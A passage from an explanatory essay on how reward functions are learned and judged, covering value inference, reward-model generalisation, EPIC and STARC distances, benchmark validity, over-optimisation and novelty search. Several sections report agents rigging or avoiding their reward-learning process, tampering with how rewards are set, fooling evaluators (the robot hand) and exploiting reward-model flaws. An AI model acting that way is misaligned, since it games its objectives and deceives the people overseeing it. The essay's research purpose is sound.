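Some researchers make more specific assumptions about how people go wrong. A program built on the assumption that people overvalue immediate rewards can interpret the doughnut buyer differently. Suppose he sometimes takes a longer route home that avoids the bakery. This makes little sense if he simply loves doughnuts, but one might expect it from someone who wants to stop buying them and knows he will give in if he passes the shop.

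Others start from tasks with known goals. They could ask the artist to pick the picture with the most blue, count how often she gets it wrong, and use the result to interpret her choices about beauty. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistake in both tasks, which is a fairly weak assumption.

Another kind of evidence is how a person reached her decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and will lose only if he holds two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has those two cards. If we could see that her reasoning depended on the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the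 money. But nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so we would first have to work out which part represents the cards.

Her answer to a direct question is also behaviour, and a program can learn from it only by assuming that she is mostly honest and knows her own mind. People are not always sure which of their choices are mistakes. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambling, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

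So nobody can learn a person's values without assuming something about how those values affect what she does or says. This matters less for the artist than for the doughnut buyer. When the artist chooses between two pictures with no deadline and nothing to gain, we can reasonably assume she usually picks the one she likes.

### Reaching beyond the examples

A reward model is trained on examples that people have judged so that it can score examples they haven't. Researchers can measure how well it generalises by training it on easy mathematics problems and testing it on hard ones, since they have the answers to both.

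In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to competition problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels. They then had language models write many solutions to problems from all five levels. Weighting each solution's vote by the reward model's score produced more correct answers than taking the most common answer, and the advantage was greater on the harder problems.

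They found something similar in programming. They trained a reward model on introductory exercises and used it to choose the best of 16 attempts at harder ones. The larger of their two language models completely solved 3.3% of interview-level exercises with one attempt, and 10.7% when the reward model chose from 16. On competition exercises, the share rose from zero to 3%.

Training with the reward model improved accuracy on hard problems less than the overall result suggests. After training, one model solved 34.0% of all the mathematics problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier system that had learned from all five levels. But its accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems, while its accuracy on the easy ones rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. When Sun and colleagues used a different training method on the full range of problems, accuracy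 on the hard ones fell to 10.7%.

Other researchers have asked whether models that learn to solve easy problems can solve hard ones. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, since judging and solving can come apart. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

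(score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 56% after training on easy ones. Easy training then achieves 16 of the 20 percentage points gained from hard training, or 80% of the improvement. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%, though they noted that the benefit might shrink when the hard questions were much harder than the easy ones.

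*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the past results of thousands of language models to sort questions into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. The models improved most on neighbouring levels and sometimes did worse on distant ones than before training. Kordi and colleagues think earlier researchers were too optimistic about how well training carries over between levels, partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grades, which hardly match what is difficult for language models. A set of questions that people consider hard may therefore contain many that are easy for a model.

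The training method may also explain some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models only to reproduce example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler tasks helped with more complex ones under every method tested except plain training to reproduce example answers.

Tests of reward models themselves have mostly found that they get worse as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, assembled 3,400 step-by-step solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems, and had models find the first mistake in each or report that there was none. The existing reward models for judging steps typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025)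 gives results for a reward model trained on human judgements of solutions to MATH problems. The easiest problems come first:

| Problems | First mistake found | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.1% |

The model still accepted most correct solutions to the harder problems but found far fewer of the mistakes. Someone who used it to filter solutions would therefore let through more bad ones as the problems got harder.

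Pandit and colleagues found a steeper fall in a larger reward model, which scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 at finding the first mistake in their set of Olympiad solutions. Those solutions came from stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot, so the difficulty of the problems may explain only part of the fall.

A reward model may also have learned to reward a feature that only accompanies quality in its training examples. If the better solutions to easy problems tend to be longer, a preference for length will fit the training data but fail where longer solutions aren't better. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model relied on superficial patterns when tested for such biases, though the paper uses this result to promote its own method.

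Sometimes a judge has an ability that it does not reliably use. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four smaller, open-source models with two leading commercial ones as judges of competition-level proofs. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. With more suitable instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were general-purpose models following instructions, so it is unclear whether a trained reward model has similar unused ability.

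A learned standard can therefore be useful somewhat beyond its examples, but success on slightly harder cases is poor evidence of success on much harder ones. The artist has no answer key, but she can run a similar test by training a reward model on her choices from the first fifty rounds and checking whether it predicts her choices in the last fifty, when the pictures had become more elaborate. If its predictions get steadily worse from round to round, she should not trust it to judge pictures from a whole night's search.

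### When the evaluator is mistaken about what happened

Hard cases can also mislead the people who judge them. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but they thought it was grasping the ball and gave it a good mark. The agent then learned from these mistaken marks.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the marks to what the evaluator believed she saw. They assume that she cares about certain features of behaviour and that her mark is the sum, over all the features, of

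(how far she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it)

The true value of the behaviour is the same sum, calculated from how far each feature is actually present. Suppose an evaluator gives a video 10 because she believes the hand has grasped the ball, when it is only in front of the ball. A program that takes her score at face value learns that a hand in front of a ball is worth 10. A program that accounts for her belief learns that grasping is worth 10, so it gives the actual behaviour 0.

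Some ambiguity may remain. If she believes that every grasp she sees is gentle, a mark of 10 could mean 10 for grasping and nothing for gentleness, 5 for each, or any other pair that adds up to 10. To resolve this, she would have to see a grasp she believed was rough. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about what she sees are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

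The main difficulty is finding out what the evaluator believes. If the program is wrong about that, it will draw the wrong conclusion about her values, as it would if it misjudged her biases. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. They suggest using a model of her beliefs broad enough to include the right model among many others, and building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether this would work with real evaluators. Another approach is to help evaluators see what happened, so that there are fewer mistaken beliefs to model.

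### Learning while acting

The people in the robot experiment were mistaken by accident, but an agent can also influence the evidence about what it should do. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from what those people buy that they like the products.

Researchers usually learn a reward function first and train an agent on it afterwards. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while they are already trying to maximise it. They define two properties that such a learning process should have:

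- It is *unriggable* if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle which reward function is right, and the agent's actions affect only what it finds out about those facts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, and who decides by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The banker's reward function always gives 10 and the doctor's always gives 1.

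If the parents agree with each other but the child doesn't know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because she learns the same fact whichever parent she asks.

Suppose instead that each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss. The process is still unriggable, since she has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either of them. But it is not uninfluenceable, because if her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", her choice of whom to ask determines which reward function she gets.

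If the child knows in advance that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, because she can ask her mother and get 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function the child ends up with. Asking her mother now gives 9 by the banker's reward function, where asking her father would give 10. It gives 0 by the doctor's, where asking her father would give 1. Asking her mother is therefore worse by both reward functions, but she still does it, because she then gets 9 by the banker's, which is more than the 1 she would get by the doctor's if she asked her father.

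An agent may also avoid learning its reward function. In a simulation, Armstrong and colleagues put an agent on a small grid with a parent on either side, money above it and a stethoscope below. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked one of them, its reward was the average of two reward functions, one of which was the doctor's. It took the money without asking either parent and scored 4.9 by that average, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, when it could have scored 0.9 by picking up the stethoscope.

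Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent normally earns its reward by winning. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the rewards for the two sides. Whether or not it presses the button, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a win by White, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses the button, it will earn its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

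Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise a reward function that someone writes and puts in an envelope. If she wrote it an hour ago, the agent cannot affect what she wrote. If she will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write its own first. As a remedy, they propose telling the agent to maximise whatever she would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still tamper with the envelope, but would gain nothing by doing so.

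This requires the agent to work out what would have happened without it, which may be very hard. It also creates a problem for people who are still making up their minds. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one needs a lot of careful work in advance. But people often cannot settle their criteria in advance, as practitioners found when they graded language models' outputs.

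The artist would have the same conflict if her program learned her taste while it drew. A program that aimed for high scores from its latest formula could raise them by showing her pictures that led her to like whatever was easiest to draw. She could avoid this by choosing the pictures for her comparisons before the search begins and not updating the formula until the search ends. But her comparisons would then leave out the new kinds of picture that the search finds, which are the ones she most needs the formula to score well.

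## Can a reward function be judged without optimising for it?

A learned reward function can have a very small average error and still be disastrous to follow. The obvious way to check the function, where somebody knows the true values, is to measure the average difference between those values and its scores. Suppose an agent can choose between 100 actions, and the best is truly worth 1. The learned function scores 99 of them correctly, but gives the last one 2 when its true value is −1. The error on that action is 3, so the average error is only 0.03. But an agent that looks for the highest score will choose that action and get −1 when it could have got 1, so its regret is 2.

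A smaller average error need not reduce the regret. With 10,000 actions and one mistake of the same size, the average error is 0.0003 and the regret is still 2. Someone who tests the original function on ten actions picked at random has a 90% chance of missing the mistake, whereas the agent is certain to find it. A limit on the largest error would protect against this. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1, the agent can lose at most 0.2, because the action it chooses may be overrated by 0.1 and the best one underrated by 0.1. But to establish such a limit, someone would have to know about every action, including those nobody has tried.

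*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why tests on examples have this weakness. Such tests can show only that a function is accurate on examples like the ones tested, and optimising the function leads an agent to different ones. This is one reason *Goodhart's law* holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the law's usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

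Researchers can also train an agent on the function and see what it does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. The agent may behave badly because the training failed, even though the function was right, or behave well even though the function is wrong. Suppose a robot should put a cup on the shelf or, failing that, on the table, and never on the floor. If the function instead ranks the shelf first, the floor second and the table last, the robot will pass every test in which the shelf has room, but it will put the cup on the floor when the shelf is full.

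### Different numbers, same behaviour

Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare a learned reward function with the true one without training an agent on either. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other does not work. If we multiply every reward by 1,000, the numbers change enormously, but the agent has no reason to act differently. If we multiply one copy of the rewards by 0.001 and another by −0.001, the two copies are almost equal, but they reward opposite behaviour.

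Multiplying by a positive number is one change that leaves the best behaviour the same. Another is *potential-based shaping*, which moves rewards earlier or later along a route. A programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to another state s′, it gains the potential of s′ and loses that of s. With both changes, the formula is

new reward = λ × old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

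where λ is any positive number and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward still counts if it comes one step later.

For example, a robot in a hall has to reach the kitchen, either directly or through the study. λ and γ are both 1, and the potentials are 1 for the hall, 10 for the study and 4 for the kitchen.

| Move | Old reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 |
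| Hall to study | 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 11 |
| Study to kitchen | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −2 |

Under the old rewards, the direct route earns 5 and the route through the study earns 6. Under the new ones, they earn 8 and 9. The study's potential cancels out because the robot gains 10 on entering and loses 10 on leaving. Both routes therefore gain 3, and the route through the study is still better by 1.

The subtraction matters because, without it, a robot given a bonus of 9 for entering the study could walk in and out all day, much as the boat in CoastRunners went round in circles. With shaping, the robot gains 9 when it enters and loses 9 when it leaves. Gleave and colleagues credit this result to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who also showed in 1999 that anything else a programmer might add to the rewards would change the best behaviour in some possible environment.

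### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues call their measure *EPIC*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It works as follows:

1. Collect a wide sample of moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Standardise each reward function. To the reward for a move from s to s′, add γ times the average reward for moving on from s′. Then subtract the average reward for moving on from s, and γ times the average reward for all moves.
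3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over the sample.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Step 2 removes any shaping. If a programmer raises the study's potential, the rewards for moving into the study rise and the rewards for moving out of it fall, but the averages that EPIC adds and subtracts change by exactly enough to cancel these changes. Step 3 removes differences of scale, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't affect a correlation. The distance between the robot's old and new rewards is therefore 0. Two opposite functions have a distance of 1, and two unrelated functions have a distance of about 0.71.

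Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that behaves perfectly by the learned function has a regret of at most

16 × K × (size of the true rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K accounts for moves that are rare in the sample but that the agent makes often. If the agent makes a move 50 times as often as it appears in the sample, K has to be at least 50.

The example with 100 actions shows why K is needed. If the true values of the 99 correctly scored actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the EPIC distance between the learned and true functions is about 0.46, which is large enough to reveal the problem that the average error missed. With 10,000 actions the distance falls to about 0.05, although the agent still loses 2. The bound still holds, but K has risen from 100 to 10,000, making it too loose to guarantee anything. A small EPIC distance is therefore reassuring only if the sample includes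 many of the actions the agent will take once trained, and it may be impossible to know which those are beforehand.

EPIC's averages can include impossible moves, such as one from the hall straight to the roof. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned function is likely to score such moves inaccurately, since it was never trained on them. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) to give stronger guarantees. STARC takes into account which moves are possible in a given environment and how likely they are. It also ignores how a reward is split between an action's possible outcomes when the average is unchanged, which is another harmless difference. If an action leads to a win half the time, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing averages the same as a reward of 5 either way.

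Once a STARC distance has removed these differences and adjusted for scale, it is zero exactly when the two functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove two further results. Suppose an agent changes its behaviour to something that the learned function scores at least as highly. Then its loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results, is

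- never more than U × distance, and
- at least L × distance for some such change,

where U and L are positive numbers that do not depend on which reward functions are compared. If U is 2 and the distance is 0.01, the agent can lose at most 2% of that gap. The lower limit means that a large distance is never a false alarm, in the sense that the learned function really would approve some harmful change. But the agent might never make that change, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of regret is a strict one.

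They tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. EPIC correlated with regret at 0.778, and a comparable STARC distance at 0.856. In a larger environment, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance between a function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. Still, the copy came out closer to the original than any other function did, and the original's exact opposite came out furthest away. The estimates could therefore rank reward functions but not show how good any of them was.

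A mid-range distance is also easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart on one version of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A learned reward function that is 0.45 away from the true one is therefore hardly better than a random one.

### Where the true reward comes from

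The EPIC and STARC distances can show whether a learned reward function is good only by comparing it with the true one. Skalse and colleagues had the true function because they wrote or generated all the functions themselves. Gleave and colleagues admit that it is rarely available outside benchmarks. Using these distances therefore shifts the circularity to the choice of a reference function without removing it.

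Gleave and colleagues suggest that if a trusted reference is expensive to consult, researchers can use it a limited number of times to build a cheaper substitute. If the substitute is within 0.02 of the reference, and a learned function is 0.05 from the substitute, then the learned function is at most 0.07 from the reference. Somebody still has to trust the reference. They also suggest learning reward functions by different methods and grouping those that are close together, since a large group is more likely to be right. But the methods may agree because they share a mistake, which is a risk whenever nobody knows the true values.

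If the distance between the artist's two formulas is close to zero, it hardly matters which one she uses for the search, because the best result under one would score close to the best possible under the other. If the distance is large, she still has to find out which formula is better.

### Do benchmark scores predict what training will do?

Developers who train language models usually judge reward models by a simpler method, using benchmarks of questions with answers already marked as better or worse. A reward model's score is the share of cases in which it rates the better answer higher. This is average accuracy again, so it matters whether reward models with high scores also give good results when developers train language models with them.

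Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine leading reward models. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 questions, and every reward model scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers then trained a copy of Llama to prefer the answers that model had scored highest. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes.

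The untrained model had a rating of 1178. The best copy reached 1216, but four of the nine scored slightly below 1178, a difference small enough to be chance. Among these leading reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the established benchmark, tended to produce worse results. Frick and colleagues' own benchmark predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's scores in its weakest subjects also predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model in training can exploit any weakness, as the agent with 100 actions did.

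With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible, by the usual calculation, with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, and some of those would have matched the votes well by luck. The training was also mild, because the language model learned from answers it had already written and so had little opportunity to find new ones that the reward model overrated.

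Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested far more reward models and used them in two ways. On most of their benchmark's 1,865 questions, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. This is perhaps unsurprising, since picking the best of 16 ready-made answers is much the same task as picking the best of four.

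Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train a language model that wrote new answers as it learned. Reward models with very low benchmark scores still produced poor language models. But those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, provided they had been built from the same starting model as the language model and trained on similar kinds of question. When either was different, the results were much worse, and some of the highest scorers hardly helped at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model rather than simply use the model itself.

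*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judge models with nearly the same benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 on three benchmarks, and RRM-32B scored 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but on independent tests the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

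Lai and colleagues think this happened because RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and happens to use bullets, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that picks the kind answer because of its bullets gets full marks on the benchmark, but a model trained on its verdicts will learn to write bullets. On the first benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

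This explanation is plausible, but it isn't the only one. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model it was training, which Malik and colleagues found to be an advantage. A single model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Checking reasons may well be better than checking verdicts alone, but it requires someone to know which reasons are good.

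Benchmarks for individual taste, which is what the artist cares about, are much less predictive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how well three of them rank reward models in the order of their later results. When the reward models were used for training, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark and 0.14 and 0.03 for the others. When they were used to pick the best of several answers, the figures were 0.26, 0.09 and 0.09. The new benchmark did best in both uses, but even a correlation of 0.37 is a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

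### How true quality rises and falls

Even a useful reward model can do harm if an agent searches too hard for actions that score well under it, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. In the example of the 100 actions, suppose again that the true values of the 99 correctly scored actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent looks at some actions picked at random and takes the one with the highest score. If it looks at only one, the true value of its choice is 0.49 on average. If it looks at six, the average is about 0.75, since it will probably find a good action and has only a 6% chance of meeting the bad one. With 20 the average falls to 0.57, with 50 it is about zero, and with all 100 it is −1. The average score under the learned function rises throughout, so the agent can't tell from its scores that anything is wrong.

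Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in language models. Human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to stand in for the truth. It judged pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its verdicts. They then optimised for a proxy and watched the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which is larger the more the optimised model's answers differ from the original's. When a proxy picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed

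gold score = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers

gold score = d(α − β ln d) for training by reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The α term represents the early gains and the β term the growing harm. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which a search reaches by picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Any further search would make the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

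Some of the shortfall comes from ordinary luck. A high score is partly due to quality and partly to error, so the top scorer is usually not quite as good as its score. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a picture that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point above the mean in quality. But such luck would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that there must also have been another cause, such as rare but very large errors.

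Training the proxies on more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising a model for moving away from its original answers, a common precaution, helped no more than stopping the training early.

The pattern also appears when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

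Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, which they derive from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn at random from a bell curve, and the only evidence about quality is a set of M comparisons. These comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a search can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. The most that anyone can gain over an average answer is therefore about

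σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(2pM))

where σ is how widely quality varies, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, and K is now the KL divergence that the developer allows. So a harder search stops helping once K exceeds what the data can support, and more data stops helping if K is too small to make use of it.

A test of the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score at each amount of data followed the predicted curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

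A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxies almost equally well, so these experiments do not establish the exact shape of the curve, though they do rule out growth in proportion to the data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences, or by training a model instead of picking from its answers.

They also found each peak by looking at the gold score, as Gao and colleagues had. A developer without a gold model cannot see where the peak is, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the true quality has begun to fall. All these experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. They measure how quickly a proxy diverges from the gold model under optimisation, but they cannot reveal a fault in the gold model itself.

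### Ng's working rule

Developers without a gold model usually rely on human judges. Andrew Ng's letter *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (The Batch, April 2025) gives a practical rule for automatic evaluations of products such as customer-service chatbots. If a skilled human judge finds version A of a system much better than version B, the evaluation should give A a much higher score. If the two are about equally good, their scores should be similar. When the evaluation breaks this rule, the team should correct the evaluation.

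Ng wants teams to start quickly, with perhaps five examples and an evaluation that covers only part of what matters, then improve the evaluation and the system together. As in preference learning, the human judge only has to compare two existing chatbots and does not need to notice small differences between them.

But the rule depends on the team having a skilled judge, which was Hume's problem with critics. It also treats the evaluation as wrong whenever she disagrees with it. If she prefers confident answers whether or not they are true, the team will keep adjusting a sound evaluation until it has the same flaw. Reflective equilibrium would at least let the team question her verdict.

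An evaluation can also pass Ng's test and fail later. In one of his examples, a chatbot should issue a refund and send the customer a suitable message, and he suggests the team might begin by checking only the refund. That check may rank the first few versions correctly, because a chatbot that handles refunds well probably writes decent messages too. If the team trains the chatbot to score well on it, the chatbot may issue every refund and send messages that make no sense. The judge would notice this if she compared the new version with an old one, so the team has to keep consulting her as the system improves.

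The artist can use Ng's rule and measure over-optimisation at the same time, with herself in place of the gold model. For each formula, she could take the highest-scoring picture out of 10, then out of 100, then out of 1,000, repeat this a few dozen times, and compare the winners without knowing how many pictures each was chosen from. If she prefers the winners from 100 to those from 10, but not those from 1,000 to those from 100, she has a rough idea of how far she can trust that formula. This test requires optimising for the formula a little, but she doesn't have to see the picture that would score highest under it.

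## Is an accurate standard also a good guide for search?

An accurate standard can be a poor guide for search. A four-digit combination lock is a perfectly accurate test of a finished attempt, because it opens only for the right combination. But it stays shut whether a thief has three digits right or none, so he may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If a worn lock accepts the same combination but clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, he can find each digit separately and needs at most 40 tries.

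The artist's formula similarly has to do two things. It has to pick out the best pictures once the program has drawn them and, earlier in the night, when all the pictures are still poor, favour the ones whose descendants will be good.

### A maze with a misleading score

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed that an accurate standard can be a poor guide for search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze to a goal. A robot's score was a constant minus its straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. Robots that reached the goal got the highest scores, so the score was an accurate measure of success.

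But the mazes had dead ends close to the goal. A robot stuck in one of these scored well, although it was no nearer to finding the way. In the harder maze, robots had to explore places with much lower scores to reach the goal, but the search kept discarding robots that did. Researchers call a fitness function *deceptive* if it leads a search away from what it is supposed to find.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards robots only for ending up somewhere new:

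novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the squared distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including earlier robots kept in an archive. If k is 3, a robot that ends 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores 3, and one that ends 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. Once many robots have ended in the same dead end, another that ends there scores almost zero.

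They ran each kind of search 40 times on each maze, and included one that gave robots random scores. The table shows how many runs succeeded:

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

A later passage in the paper gives four successes instead of three for closeness on the hard maze, but with either figure, closeness did no better than random scores. To solve the medium maze, novelty search had to test about 18,000 robots on average, and the search for closeness had to test about 56,000.

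Novelty search still used the goal to determine when to stop. The program checked whether each robot had come within five units of it. The standard for recognising a solution was therefore different from the standard used to find it.

One could object that straight-line distance was simply a bad fitness function, and that the distance left to travel along the corridors would have favoured robots on the right route. But to calculate that distance, a programmer would first have to work out the route. This is easy with a map of a maze, but in many problems nobody knows the route.

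For example, when Lehman and Stanley rewarded simulated two-legged robots for the distance they travelled, the robots covered 2.88 metres on average in 15 seconds, and more than 40% of the runs settled on ways of moving that took fewer than four steps. With novelty search the average was 4.04 metres, and the best robot covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best robot rewarded for distance. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls over at once may be closer to walking than one that topples a long way forwards, but the second would score higher on distance.

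### Deciding what counts as different

Novelty search works badly when it is too easy to do something new. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for closeness in 2. A robot could always reach somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about getting through the maze.

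Novelty search also requires someone to decide which differences between robots count. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because the task was to reach a particular place, so they were already using some knowledge of what they wanted. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

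But the description didn't have to be very precise. Recording each robot's position at 200 moments, which takes 400 numbers, did not significantly harm the search. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions. Novelty search selects robots for being different rather than promising, and the programmer can roughly define what counts as different without knowing the route. For pictures, even a rough definition may be hard to give. If the artist's program counted how many dots differ between two pictures, it could keep producing random static, because each picture would count as new.

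### Reward models as teachers

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still give almost as little guidance as the lock that doesn't click. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the training of language models. As with the video scripts, training depends on differences between scores, so a model learns very slowly if its usual answers all get nearly the same score.

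They measure how well a reward model separates the answers by the *reward variance*, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the mean. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.09. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.0001, although the ranking is the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the answers by a given amount is at least proportional to

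1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

With the closer scores, this minimum is nearly ten times as long.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the variance, so the reward models were put on the same scale before they were compared. A reward model can still have a low variance if it uses most of its scale for answers that the learner hardly ever gives. A teacher who marks every beginner's essay between 3 and 4 out of 100, and keeps the higher marks for great writers, may rank the essays perfectly without helping the beginners much.

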